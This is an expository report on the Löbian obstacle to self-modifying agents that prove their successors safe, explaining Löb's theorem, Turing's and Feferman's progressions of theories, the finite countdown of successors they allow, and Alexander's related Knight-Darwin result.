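# Why an agent that must prove its successors safe needs a descending chain of theories, and what that chain costs

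## What an agent must prove before building a successor

A self-modifying agent is a program that can rewrite its own code or build a second program to take over its work. It needs a reason to expect that the new program will serve the same goal. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that accept only a formal proof as that reason, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of agents very like itself, so that the pattern repeats.

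In 1955 Martin Löb proved a theorem in mathematical logic that prevents an agent from using its own axioms to justify trusting a successor that reasons from those same axioms. The agent can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but a line of ever weaker successors eventually ends. To avoid this, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used an endless chain of theories, in which an agent using one theory can trust a successor using the next, but the chain has drawbacks too.

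Yudkowsky explained why an agent should prove its rewrites safe in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the paper. If the agent relies on statistical testing, and each rewrite still has an independent 1 per cent chance of ruin, its chance of avoiding ruin over a hundred rewrites is about 37 per cent. With proofs, the risk does not accumulate in this way, because safety depends on whether the axioms are true. If they are, the hundredth rewrite is as safe as the first.

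The post acknowledges that a realistic AI would look very different from the model. It compares the model to a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. Nobody can build such a player, but someone who can't describe one is confused about chess. A commenter objected that the model might be one of ten billion that are about equally likely to resemble real AI. The reply was that a precise model at least lets people state precisely what it fails to do. The model's logic holds regardless of how useful the model is.

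### Theories, proofs and numbers

A theory is a set of axioms that a program can list, together with everything provable from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every natural number. PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4 and that x + y = y + x for all x and y. ZFC, the usual axiom system for set theory, is far stronger, and mathematicians can carry out most of mathematics in it. Every theory discussed below contains PA.

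The formulas of PA are about numbers, but in 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how they can also describe proofs, by giving every string of symbols a number, called its code. For example, if the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the symbol = has the number 2, the formula 0 = 0 can have the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it has a code too. We can check mechanically whether n is the code of a proof of φ in the theory T by decoding n and testing each line, and PA proves the correct answer for each particular n. The statement "for some n, n is the code of a proof of φ in T" therefore expresses, in the language of arithmetic, that T proves φ. Logicians shorten it to □φ and attach the name of the theory when it would otherwise be unclear which one is meant.

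A theory is consistent if it does not prove 0 = 1. PA with the extra axiom 2 + 2 = 5 is inconsistent, because PA already proves that 2 + 2 = 4 and that 4 ≠ 5, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including 0 = 1. The consistency of a theory T can be written as a statement of arithmetic, "no n is the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T", usually abbreviated Con(T). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, a consistent theory containing a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An inconsistent theory can, because it proves everything. For that reason, as the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* remarks, a theory's proof of its own consistency would reassure nobody.

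A theory is sound if it proves only statements that are true of the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Soundness is stronger than consistency. If PA is consistent, then PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is also consistent, because a contradiction would let PA prove its own consistency by reductio, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. But the new theory is unsound, because the added axiom is false. The theory proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, yet for each particular number 0, 1, 2 and so on, it also proves that the number does not code such a proof.

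Such a theory is false of the ordinary numbers, but its axioms hold in a nonstandard model, a number system that obeys PA and begins 0, 1, 2, … and then has elements larger than all of these. The code for the "proof" of 0 = 1 is one of these extra elements, so nobody could write the proof down.

Nonstandard models of arithmetic are easy to construct with the compactness theorem, by which a set of sentences has a model if every finite subset has one (Burgess 2012, *Nonstandard Models*). The construction starts with all the true sentences of arithmetic and adds a new name c, with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any finite selection of these axioms is true if c names a large enough ordinary number, so the whole set has a model, in which c exceeds every ordinary number. The same sentences of arithmetic are true in this model as in the ordinary numbers. Even the full list of arithmetical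 truths therefore doesn't determine what the arithmetical terms mean, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nonstandard Models* points out. Models of PA plus "PA is inconsistent" differ more from the ordinary numbers, because Con(PA) is false in them although it is true of the ordinary numbers.

Much of what follows depends on the form of a statement. In this report, a statement is checkable if a program can determine whether it is true by a calculation of known length, as with "28 is the sum of its proper divisors".

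| Name | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | for some n, a checkable fact holds | some number above 6 is the sum of its proper divisors |
| Π1 | for every n, a checkable fact holds | every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes |
| Σ2 | for some m, for every n, a checkable fact holds | there is a last pair of twin primes (for some m, for every n above m, n and n + 2 are not both prime) |

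PA proves every true Σ1 statement, because some particular number makes the statement true and PA can verify that number by calculation. PA also refutes every false Π1 statement by working through a counterexample, but it may fail to prove a true one, such as Con(PA). PA offers neither guarantee for Σ2 statements. A Σ2 statement says that some number m satisfies a Π1 condition, and PA may fail to prove that condition even for the right m.

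Goals have these forms too. If a program can check what happens at each moment, "the button gets pressed at some time" is Σ1, "the world is never destroyed" is Π1, and "from some day on, the lights are always lit" is Σ2.

### The agent and its argument

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent has a goal, a list of possible actions, and a default outcome, which is what happens if it does nothing of importance. An action counts as safe here when this conditional is true: if the agent takes the action, then the goal is achieved or the default outcome remains. The agent takes an action only when it has found a proof that the action is safe.

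Building a successor is an action, so under the rule the parent must prove it safe. Suppose the parent uses the theory T, and the successor follows the same rule with proofs in a theory T′. The parent reasons in T as follows.

1. The successor's code makes it take an action b only after it has found a proof in T′ that b is safe.
2. So, for every b, if the successor takes b, then T′ proves that b is safe.
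3. For every b, if T′ proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
4. So, for every b, if the successor takes b, then the goal is achieved or the default outcome remains.
5. If the successor takes no action at all, the default outcome remains.
6. So building the successor is safe.

The parent licenses the successor by completing this argument, which means proving in the parent's theory that any action the successor takes based on the successor's own proofs will serve the goal.

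Lines 1 and 2 are claims about a piece of software, and the parent can establish them by reading it. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), split the agent into two parts. A "suggester", which can be arbitrarily clever and opaque, proposes an action together with a proof. A simple verifier checks the proof, and if it finds a fault, the agent follows a fixed fallback policy. The parent therefore needs to understand only the verifier to establish line 2. In their version, a proof must show that the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback, but the argument has the same structure.

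Line 5 is another fact about the code and its surroundings, and lines 4 and 6 are routine steps. The remaining line is line 3, which goes from "provable" to "true".

Line 3 is one case of a general principle, the soundness schema of T′, which logicians call uniform reflection. The schema consists of the axioms "if T′ proves φ(x), then φ(x)", one for each formula φ, with x standing for any number. A theory has full trust in another when it proves the other's entire soundness schema, and limited trust when it proves only the cases where φ has some restricted form. The licensing argument uses a single case, with "b is safe" for φ, but a parent that does not know what goals and actions will come up later would want every case.

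### Why the parent argues about every action at once

A parent that knew exactly what its successor was going to do could prove that action safe itself, so it wouldn't need line 3 or the successor's proofs. But it would then have done all of the successor's thinking in advance. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a paper by Fallenstein and Soares on the subject, calls the underlying point the Vingean principle, which says that an agent that could predict its smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. So the parent has to reason abstractly. In the licensing argument it does this by saying "for every b", without naming any action the successor will actually take. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, the argument also covers everything the successor might observe, which the parent can't know beforehand.

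For any single number n, PA proves "if n is the code of a proof of φ in PA, then φ". If n is such a code, PA proves φ itself, and if it isn't, PA proves that by a direct check. A parent that has a particular proof can therefore use it without any theory of trust. But the licensing argument needs a single guarantee that covers all proofs, including those nobody has found yet, and the parent lacks one.

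### Löb's theorem

The obstacle is Löb's theorem, which answered a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Löb showed that it does by proving the more general theorem.

*Löb's theorem.* If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

The converse is trivial, since a theory that proves φ also proves any conditional ending in φ. So T can prove "if φ is provable in T, then φ" for exactly those sentences φ that T proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* points out how odd this is. Everything PA proves is true of the natural numbers, yet PA can prove "if this sentence is provable in PA, then it holds" only for sentences it already proves.

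Löb's proof relies on three properties of □, which hold for PA and for stronger theories of the usual kind.

- (a) If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. A proof is a finite object, and T can check it.
- (b) T proves that if □(φ → χ) and □φ, then □χ. Set one proof after the other and add a line.
- (c) T proves that if □φ, then □□φ. This is property (a) carried out inside T, and *The Unprovability of Consistency* puts the details at about a dozen tedious pages.

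The proof also needs a self-referential sentence L that T proves is equivalent to "□L → φ". The diagonal lemma provides one. Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of the following.

1. □L → □(□L → φ), from the definition of L with (a) and (b)
2. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 1 with (b)
3. □L → □□L, by (c)
4. □L → □φ, from lines 2 and 3
5. □φ → φ, the assumption
6. □L → φ, from lines 4 and 5
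7. L, because line 6 is what L is equivalent to
8. □L, from line 7 with (a)
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8

The chapter pairs this with a mock proof that Santa is real, a version of Curry's paradox. It uses a sentence S that means "If S is true, then Santa is real". Suppose S is true. Then Santa is real. This shows that if S is true, Santa is real, which is exactly what S means. So S is true, and therefore Santa is real. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable", which turns the paradox into a theorem because a consistent theory need not prove the assumption in line 5.

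Gödel's second theorem is the special case where φ is 0 = 1. The assumption "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to Con(T), so if T proves Con(T), it also proves 0 = 1.

### The line that fails

If the parent and successor use the same theory, then T′ is T. Lines 1 and 2 of the licensing argument don't change, because they concern code. Line 3 becomes "for every b, if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe", and the parent must prove this in T.

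Suppose T could prove line 3. T can also prove that if it proves all actions safe, then it proves each action b safe. Together, these give T a proof of "if T proves that all actions are safe, then all actions are safe". By Löb's theorem, T then proves that all actions are safe, including any that would defeat the goal. In Fallenstein and Soares's setting, the corresponding absurdity is a proof that the fallback policy is the worst possible policy. A consistent parent can therefore prove line 3 only when it can already prove that all actions are safe, in which case the successor could act at random. Otherwise the argument stops at line 2. The parent knows that its successor will take only actions that T proves safe, but it cannot conclude that those actions are safe.

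This is the Löbian obstacle. Even so, if T is sound, every action the successor takes will be safe, and the people who built the parent presumably relied on this reasoning when they switched it on. The parent cannot reason the same way about a program it designs. Löb's theorem blocks the usual proof of line 4, which relies on the soundness of the successor's theory, but it does not rule out every other proof.

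Adding the missing trust to a theory's own axioms makes the theory inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares note that the diagonal lemma allows a theory whose axioms include its own soundness schema. With 0 = 1 in place of φ, the schema asserts the theory's own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the theory cannot be consistent. It therefore proves every action safe, and an agent that uses it would allow any action. Adding PA's soundness schema to PA avoids this problem, because the resulting stronger theory asserts PA's soundness but not its own. A parent that uses the stronger theory can approve a successor that uses PA, but the successor's theory is weaker, which leaves one fewer step before the chain ends.

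### What a proof of consistency buys

Full trust is a strong requirement, but a proof of consistency already provides a useful part of it. Fallenstein gives the argument in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop. Suppose T proves Con(T′), and let φ be a Π1 statement. The following argument then works in T.

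1. If φ is false, it has a counterexample, and T′ proves "not φ" by checking that counterexample.
2. So if T′ proves φ and φ is false, T′ is inconsistent.
3. T′ is consistent, so if T′ proves φ, then φ is true.

T must be able to prove the first line, and it can, because PA itself proves that every true Σ1 statement is provable. For the reverse direction, 0 = 1 counts as a Π1 statement, since putting "for every n" in front of it doesn't change its meaning. Because 0 = 1 is false, trusting T′ about it means holding that T′ doesn't prove it, and so that T′ is consistent. Proving a theory consistent is therefore equivalent to trusting all its Π1 theorems.

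This may be all an agent needs if its goal is Π1. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world", which is Π1 if a bounded computation can check whether the world still exists at time t. If it is also checkable whether a given action is taken, then the statement that the action serves such a goal is Π1 too, and line 3 follows from the consistency of T′.

For goals of other forms, a theory's consistency does not guarantee that its theorems are true. PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is consistent but proves a false Σ1 sentence. A successor that relied on a theory like it might prove that the button will some day be pressed when it never will be, and never derive a contradiction. Requiring only consistency does not remove the Löbian obstacle either. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T cannot prove Con(T), so a parent cannot trust a successor that uses the parent's own theory, even about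 Π1 statements.

### Strength and skill

The requirement limits the strength of a successor's theory, not how clever the successor can be. A theory's strength depends on which statements have proofs from its axioms, regardless of who looks for those proofs or how fast. Imagine two programs that search for proofs in PA, one testing a thousand candidates a second and the other a billion. The faster one may settle in an hour a question that would take the slower one a century, but both can prove the same theorems, and neither will ever find a proof of Con(PA). A third program that has Con(PA) as an axiom can prove it in one line, even if it is slower than both.

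Fallenstein and Soares's design puts an agent's skill and its theory in separate parts. The suggester contains the skill, such as searching well and guessing which actions are worth a proof, and the verifier contains the theory. A parent can give its successor a far better suggester and the same verifier without changing the licensing argument, because that argument does not depend on the suggester. A successor can also be much more capable than its parent while using a weaker theory, as long as that theory can prove the theorems the successor needs in practice.

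The obstacle depends only on the theory, so an agent can't avoid it by making a smaller change. It blocks both a complete redesign and a rewrite that only speeds up the search. It even blocks changing nothing, because in this setting an agent that leaves its code alone is still choosing which program will act at the next moment, and that program uses the theory T.

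## How Turing's and Feferman's progressions of theories are built

PA cannot prove its own consistency, but someone who accepts PA can add Con(PA) as an axiom, then add the consistency of the enlarged theory, and so on. Alan Turing investigated how many truths this process can reach in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). Solomon Feferman studied the same question with stronger axioms in *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories* (1962). Both built ascending progressions, sequences of theories that start from a base theory, where each later theory adds axioms expressing trust in the earlier ones.

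In modern form, as Walsh (2020), in *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis*, sets it out, the construction has three rules.

1. T_0 is the base theory, here PA.
2. T_(α+1) is T_α plus new axioms about T_α. In a consistency progression the new axiom is Con(T_α), and in Feferman's progression the new axioms are the whole soundness schema of T_α.
3. If α has no immediate predecessor, T_α contains the axioms of all the earlier theories and nothing else.

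### Counting past the finite

The third rule matters only after infinitely many steps. The labels α are ordinals, which allow counting to continue past that point. The finite ordinals are 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first ordinal after all of them is ω, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on, and the first ordinal after all of those is ω·2. For example, the list of even numbers followed by odd numbers, 0, 2, 4, …, 1, 3, 5, …, has length ω·2, with 1 at position ω and 3 at position ω+1. Larger ordinals include, in increasing order, ω·3, ω² (which is ω·ω), ω³ and ω^ω.

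Ordinals are the lengths of well-orderings, which are orderings in which every descent ends. In the list above, a descent from 3 can step to 1, but the next step must land on an even number, and only finitely many numbers come before that one. The fractions in their usual order are not well-ordered, because 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on descend without end.

With the soundness schema as the added material, the progression begins like this.

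| Theory | Axioms |
|---|---|
| T_0 | PA |
| T_1 | T_0 and the soundness schema of T_0 |
| T_2 | T_1 and the soundness schema of T_1 |
| T_ω | everything in T_0, T_1, T_2, … |
| T_(ω+1) | T_ω and the soundness schema of T_ω |
| T_(ω·2) | everything in T_ω, T_(ω+1), T_(ω+2), … |

T_ω proves that T_0 is consistent, that T_1 is consistent, and so on for each finite n, but it does not prove the single statement "for every n, T_n is consistent". A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so any contradiction in T_ω would be a contradiction in some T_n. The single statement is therefore equivalent to Con(T_ω), which first becomes provable in T_(ω+1).

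### Notations

Con(T_ω) is a statement of arithmetic, and to write it down we need a program that lists the axioms of T_ω. So the progression must run along notations, which are numbers that encode instructions for building ordinals, rather than along the ordinals themselves. Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene developed the standard system of notations, called Kleene's O. It has a notation for 0. If a is a notation for α, then suc(a) is a notation for α+1. If a program e outputs an endless sequence of notations for larger and larger ordinals, each notation built from the one before, then lim(e) is a notation for the first ordinal above them all. The ordinals that have notations are called computable.

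Each finite ordinal has exactly one notation, but ω has infinitely many. For example, one program outputs the notations for 0, 1, 2, 3, ... and another outputs those for 0, 2, 4, 6, ..., and both series have ω as their limit. T_ω has the same theorems whichever notation we pick. The choice matters one step later, because the new axiom in T_(ω+1) is about a particular program. Two programs can list the same axioms without PA being able to prove that they do, and then the claim that the first list is consistent differs from the claim that the second is. Turing warned that there was no reason to expect the two versions of T_(ω+1) to have the same consequences.

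### What one step adds

How much a step adds depends on which axioms it uses. Local reflection is stronger than the consistency statement but weaker than the soundness schema. It consists of the axioms "if T proves φ, then φ" for each sentence φ with no free variables. The soundness schema also allows formulas with a free variable, so one axiom can cover every number.

A theorem about Goodstein sequences shows how useful the variable is. The Goodstein sequence of a number starts with that number, written as a sum of powers of 2 with the exponents written in the same way. The first step changes every 2 into a 3 and subtracts 1. The second step writes the result in powers of 3, changes every 3 into a 4 and subtracts 1 again, and later steps continue the pattern. The sequence that starts at 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The one that starts at 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and the number of steps it takes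 to reach 0 has more than 120 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0.

The proof replaces the changing base with ω throughout. The number 4 is 2², which becomes ω^ω. Next, 26 is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, which becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, and 41 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 lowers it. The ordinals therefore decrease even while the numbers grow, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals must end.

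PA can handle this argument for any one starting number, because all the ordinals that arise from it lie below some fixed tower of ω's, such as ω^(ω^ω). The taller the tower, the longer the proof that nothing descends forever below it. A mechanical recipe produces the right proof for each starting number, and PA can verify the recipe. So PA proves this:

*for every n, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence of n reaches 0.*

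For each number n, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence of n reaches 0, and PA also proves that it has such a proof for every n. But Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove the single statement that the sequence reaches 0 for every n. T_1 has the axiom "for every n, if PA proves that the sequence of n reaches 0, then it does", and Goodstein's theorem follows immediately. More generally, Halbach (2026) notes in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* that, over PA, the soundness schema is equivalent to the principle that if every instance of a formula is provable, then the formula holds of every number.

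However often we repeat local reflection, it never proves every true arithmetical statement. *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a short argument for this. It starts with an axiom "if T proves φ, then φ" and the assumption that everything T proves follows from PA together with all true Π1 statements.

- If T does not prove φ, then "T does not prove φ" is itself a true Π1 statement, and the axiom follows from it trivially.
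- If T does prove φ, then φ follows from PA and the true Π1 statements by assumption, and so does the axiom.

Either way, PA and the true Π1 statements already imply the axiom, and the same holds at every later stage. Goodstein's theorem does not follow from PA and the true Π1 statements, so no progression of this kind proves it. The argument fails for the soundness schema because one axiom of the schema covers infinitely many values of x. Each value falls under one of the two cases, but the general statement need not follow from its instances.

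### Turing's completeness theorem

Goodstein's theorem is a Π2 statement, meaning it has the form "for every m, there is some n for which a checkable fact holds". Turing was mainly interested in statements of this form and expected his progression to prove all the true ones. Feferman later showed that it could not, because it used local reflection. The result Turing did prove is about Π1 statements.

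*Turing's completeness theorem.* For every true Π1 statement θ, there is a notation a for ω+1 such that T_a proves θ.

This holds even if each step adds only a consistency statement. Con(PA), Fermat's last theorem and every other truth of that form become provable just past the first infinite stage, but the proof makes this less promising as a way around Gödel's theorem than it looks. Let θ be the statement that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

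1. Write a program e that receives a number n and tests the first n even numbers above 2. If they all pass, e outputs the ordinary notation for n. If one of them fails, e outputs suc(lim(e)), the supposed notation for the step just after the limit of e's own outputs. (A program can refer to its own code in this way by Kleene's recursion theorem, a relative of the diagonal lemma.)
2. By the rules of the progression, T_lim(e) is the union of the theories whose notations e outputs, and T_suc(lim(e)) adds the axiom Con(T_lim(e)).
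3. Suppose θ is false. From some point on, e outputs suc(lim(e)), so T_lim(e) includes T_suc(lim(e)) and with it the axiom Con(T_lim(e)). Then T_lim(e) proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.
4. PA can carry out step 3. It therefore proves that if T_lim(e) is consistent, then θ is true.
5. T_suc(lim(e)) has the consistency of T_lim(e) as an axiom, so it proves θ.

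If θ is true, no test ever fails, so the program outputs the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on, lim(e) is a genuine notation for ω, and suc(lim(e)) is one for ω+1. But none of the five steps assumed that θ is true. If θ is false, T_suc(lim(e)) still proves it, because that theory is inconsistent and proves everything. The same construction produces a "proof" of every Π1 statement, true or false, but it yields a genuine notation only when the statement is true.

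The proof does not use the infinitely many consistency axioms below ω. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that a doctored description of PA alone would be enough. This description is a program that lists the axioms of PA while testing even numbers, and adds 0 = 1 to the list if a test fails. If θ is true, the program lists exactly the axioms of PA, yet the statement that its list is consistent implies θ. Turing had to go as far as ω+1 only because each finite ordinal has a single notation, so ω is the first place where such a program can be inserted. One of the endless descending chains uses a similar conditional device for a different purpose.

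### Feferman's completeness theorem

Feferman showed that with the soundness schema at each step, the progression covers every statement of arithmetic.

*Feferman's completeness theorem.* For every true statement θ of arithmetic, there is a notation a such that T_a proves θ.

His construction needs notations only for ordinals below ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Few logicians know the original proof, because it applies the recursion theorem in such an intricate way. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives a simpler proof, which runs the progression along any ordering that a program can compute and doesn't require a notation from Kleene's O. This simpler proof has three parts.

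The first step is to construct, for each statement θ, an ordering L that is a well-ordering exactly when θ is true. For a Π1 statement, L can start as a single point while a program tests one case after another. If the program finds a counterexample, it starts adding a copy of the rational numbers above the point, which gives L infinite descending sequences. More complicated statements need longer orderings, but L encodes the truth of θ in the same way.

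Second, PA proves θ once we add induction along L, the principle that a property holds at every point of L if each point has it whenever all the points below that point do. The proof uses ACA_0, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers with the same arithmetical theorems as PA.

Third, a progression one step longer than L proves induction along L. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which also creates the obstacle for self-trusting agents. By this theorem, to prove in PA that the progression has this property, it is enough to prove it in PA on the assumption that PA proves it.

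This method also gives better bounds on the length of the progression. The classification of statements continues past Π2. A Π3 statement has the form "for every k, for some m, for every n, a checkable fact holds", and each higher level adds another alternation of "for every" and "for some". Pakhomov and colleagues show that every true Π_(2n+1) statement can be proved in a progression of length ω^n + 1 if we allow any computable ordering, and at a notation for ω^(n+1) + 1 if we keep to Kleene's O.

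| Form of the true statement | Length along a computable ordering | Ordinal in Kleene's O |
|---|---|---|
| Π1 | 2 | ω+1 |
| Π3 | ω+1 | ω²+1 |
| Π5 | ω²+1 | ω³+1 |

The entry ω+1 for Π1 statements in Kleene's O agrees with Turing's theorem. Every arithmetical truth therefore appears at some notation for an ordinal below ω^ω, which is far below Feferman's bound, and no smaller bound covers them all. These are worst-case bounds, and some statements need much less. For example, Goodstein's theorem, a Π2 statement, needs only T_1.

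### Why the theorems do not find truths

Suppose someone builds T_suc(lim(e)) to find out whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The theory proves that it is. But to rely on the proof, the person must know that suc(lim(e)) is a genuine notation, which is true only if the program never finds a counterexample, and whether it finds one is the original question. Turing drew the same conclusion about his own theorem, which he called "of no value" for this purpose. Fermat's last theorem was still open in 1939, and Turing remarked that his logic could prove it if it was true, but only by using a notation that could be assumed correct only by assuming the theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the same circularity in Feferman's theorem.

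Turing showed that no program can recognise the genuine notations. If one could, it could also list them, and by placing the listed orderings end to end we could build a notation for an ordinal larger than any on the list, which the list would have missed. No consistent theory at a single notation proves every arithmetical truth, because a program can list the theory and Gödel's theorems therefore apply to it. Feferman found paths through Kleene's O along which the theories together prove every arithmetical truth, but Walsh points out that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths themselves.

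Turing also hoped to measure the depth of a theorem by the ordinal at which it first becomes provable. This fails when we can choose notations freely, because every Π1 truth is provable at some notation for ω+1, so the measure can't separate deep truths from shallow ones. The measure becomes informative again if we fix one natural system of notations in advance. Lev Beklemishev has used progressions in this way to measure the strength of theories, by counting how many consistency steps above a weak base are needed to match a theory's Π1 theorems. However, we lose completeness when we can no longer tailor the notation to each truth.

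### The direction of the construction

Turing distinguished ingenuity, which finds mathematical proofs by following rules, from intuition, which makes judgments that no rule supplies. Gödel had shown that no set of rules could make intuition unnecessary, so Turing tried to confine it to recognizing that something is a genuine notation for an ordinal, and to make everything else mechanical. In a 1991 passage that Halbach quotes, Feferman said that the acceptability of the larger systems in a progression is implicit in accepting the first system.

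Turing and Feferman were looking for more truths, so they built their progressions upward. A person who moves from T_α to T_(α+1) relies on a judgment T_α cannot prove. In T_(α+1), the person can prove that T_α and every theory below it are sound. No theory in the progression provides such a proof about a theory above it. T_(α+1) contains all of T_α, so if T_α could prove T_(α+1) consistent, it could also prove itself consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. By the ordinary argument, an agent can therefore license only successors that use a lower theory than its own. A parent that uses T_5 can license a successor that uses T_4, but not one that uses T_5 or T_6.

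## How many successors an ascending progression can license

Suppose the designers of a self-modifying agent fix one progression and one system of notations for its ordinals, and every agent in the line uses a theory from that progression. An agent that uses T_α can license a successor that uses T_β exactly when β is smaller than α. If β is smaller, then β+1 is at most α, so T_α contains T_(β+1), including the soundness schema for T_β that the licensing argument needs. If β is equal to or larger than α, T_α cannot prove that T_β is sound, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

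The ordinal therefore falls with every successor. No sequence of ordinals falls forever, so every line of successors ends.

### Counting down

Fallenstein and Soares build their progression on ZFC instead of PA, but the count is the same. An agent that starts with T_7 can rewrite itself seven times, and they say this solution is not "particularly satisfactory". Skipping levels, for example by licensing a successor that uses T_3, only shortens the line of successors. The limit applies to the length of each line rather than the number of agents, so an agent that uses T_7 can build a thousand successors side by side, all using T_6.

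The last agent in the line uses T_0. It can still build a program whose behaviour it can check directly, such as one that carries out a fixed list of harmless actions, but it cannot license another agent that acts on proofs in a theory containing PA.

Fallenstein's 2012 post *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* presents the countdown as a game. A player starts with a score of 1. In each round an opponent, Professor Quirrell, presents a program, and the player can take the winnings, double the score, or self-destruct and lose everything. If the player doubles, the program just presented makes the player's next move. So the player should double only if that program never self-destructs and doubles only when the next program meets this same condition.

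In this game, a program called AI(n) looks through an enormous but finite list of theorems of the nth theory above PA. If the list includes a theorem that the program on offer is safe, AI(n) doubles, and otherwise it takes the winnings. AI(7) accepts AI(6), because the seventh theory proves that whatever the sixth theory proves safe is safe. AI(7) takes the winnings if Quirrell offers it a copy of itself. If Quirrell instead offers the programs AI(7), AI(6), AI(5) and so on in order, the score doubles eight times, to 256. AI(0) is then offered another AI(0) and, because it "has run out of math to believe in", as Fallenstein puts it, turns the offer down.

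A line of successors that starts at an infinite ordinal can be longer, but it is still finite. An agent that uses T_ω can license a successor that uses T_n for any finite n. But it has to pick a particular n, and then at most n more successors can follow. If it picks a million, the line can have at most 1,000,001 successors.

An agent that uses T_(ω·2) can put off that decision. For example, it can license a successor that uses T_(ω+5), and the descendant that eventually uses T_ω can pick 1000.

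| Part of the line | Successors |
|---|---|
| from T_(ω·2) to T_(ω+5) | 1 |
| from T_(ω+5) down to T_ω | 5 |
| from T_ω to T_1000 | 1 |
| from T_1000 down to T_0 | 1000 |
| total | 1007 |

If the descendant at T_ω had picked ten billion, the line would have had ten billion and seven successors, without anyone needing to know that number when the first agent started.

An agent that starts with T_(ω²) first settles how many times its line will pick a number. For example, it can license a successor that uses T_(ω·3). That successor picks a number k and licenses an agent that uses T_(ω·2+k). After k more steps, the agent at T_(ω·2) picks a number m and licenses one that uses T_(ω+m). After m more steps, the agent at T_ω picks a number n and licenses one that uses T_n, and the line ends n steps later.

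### What a larger ordinal buys

A parent that uses T_ω has to pick n before it knows how long the work will take. It might prefer to build a successor that studies the situation and then picks its own n, but it cannot license one, because it would have to prove the single statement that every T_n is sound, and T_ω proves this only for each n separately. The parent can license a successor that is limited to numbers below a million, but it still has to choose that limit in advance.

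A parent that uses T_(ω+1) does have the single statement, so it can license a successor that uses T_ω and let that successor pick n later, when it knows more. Larger ordinals allow more of these deferred choices, and the later ones can depend on what happened after the earlier ones.

*Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a post about a related system, proposed using ordinals to let an agent prove that its line of successors is endless. Soares replied in the comments that such a chain can be arbitrarily long but never infinite. The post's author later found an error in the construction. Soares also wrote that a suitable ordinal version of the system lets an agent pursue a goal of the form "this must be done eventually" and still have "a while before you must choose a deadline".

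### Whether another design could avoid the countdown

In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) reaches a limit similar to the countdown without assuming that the agents take their theories from Turing's, Feferman's or any other progression. The law in the title is Darwin's principle that no organism fertilises itself for an endless series of generations. Alexander shows that idealised artificial general intelligences (AGIs) obey a similar law if they are truthful, meaning that everything they know is true.

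The proof uses programs as notations for ordinals. A program is a notation if all its outputs are notations, and it stands for the smallest ordinal greater than those its outputs stand for. A program that stops without any output therefore stands for 0. A program that prints only that program stands for 1, and one that prints notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for ω. Alexander measures an agent by the smallest ordinal greater than all those whose notations the agent knows to be genuine.

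Suppose a parent builds a child, and knows both the child's code and that the child is truthful. The parent can write a program P that prints every notation the child would list if it went on forever listing the ones it knows. Because the child is truthful, the parent knows without running P that everything P prints is a genuine notation, and therefore that P is one too. P stands for an ordinal above all those the child can name, so the parent ranks strictly higher than the child. A line in which each parent knows its child's code and truthfulness must therefore end. Alexander had already given a rigorous version of this argument in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019).

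The theorem also covers an agent that modifies itself, if we count the modified version as the child, and a parent that chooses its child at random. If the parent knows only that the child will be one of several candidates, it must know that every candidate is truthful to know that the child is, so they all rank below it. An agent that knows its own code can print a copy of itself, but it can't know that the copy is truthful.

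Alexander finds a gap in the proof. If two parents each write part of a child and keep that part secret from each other, neither knows the child's whole code, and the proof does not show that the child ranks below either parent. But if one earlier agent built both parents, and could work out from them what the child's code is and that the child is truthful, the child still ranks below that agent.

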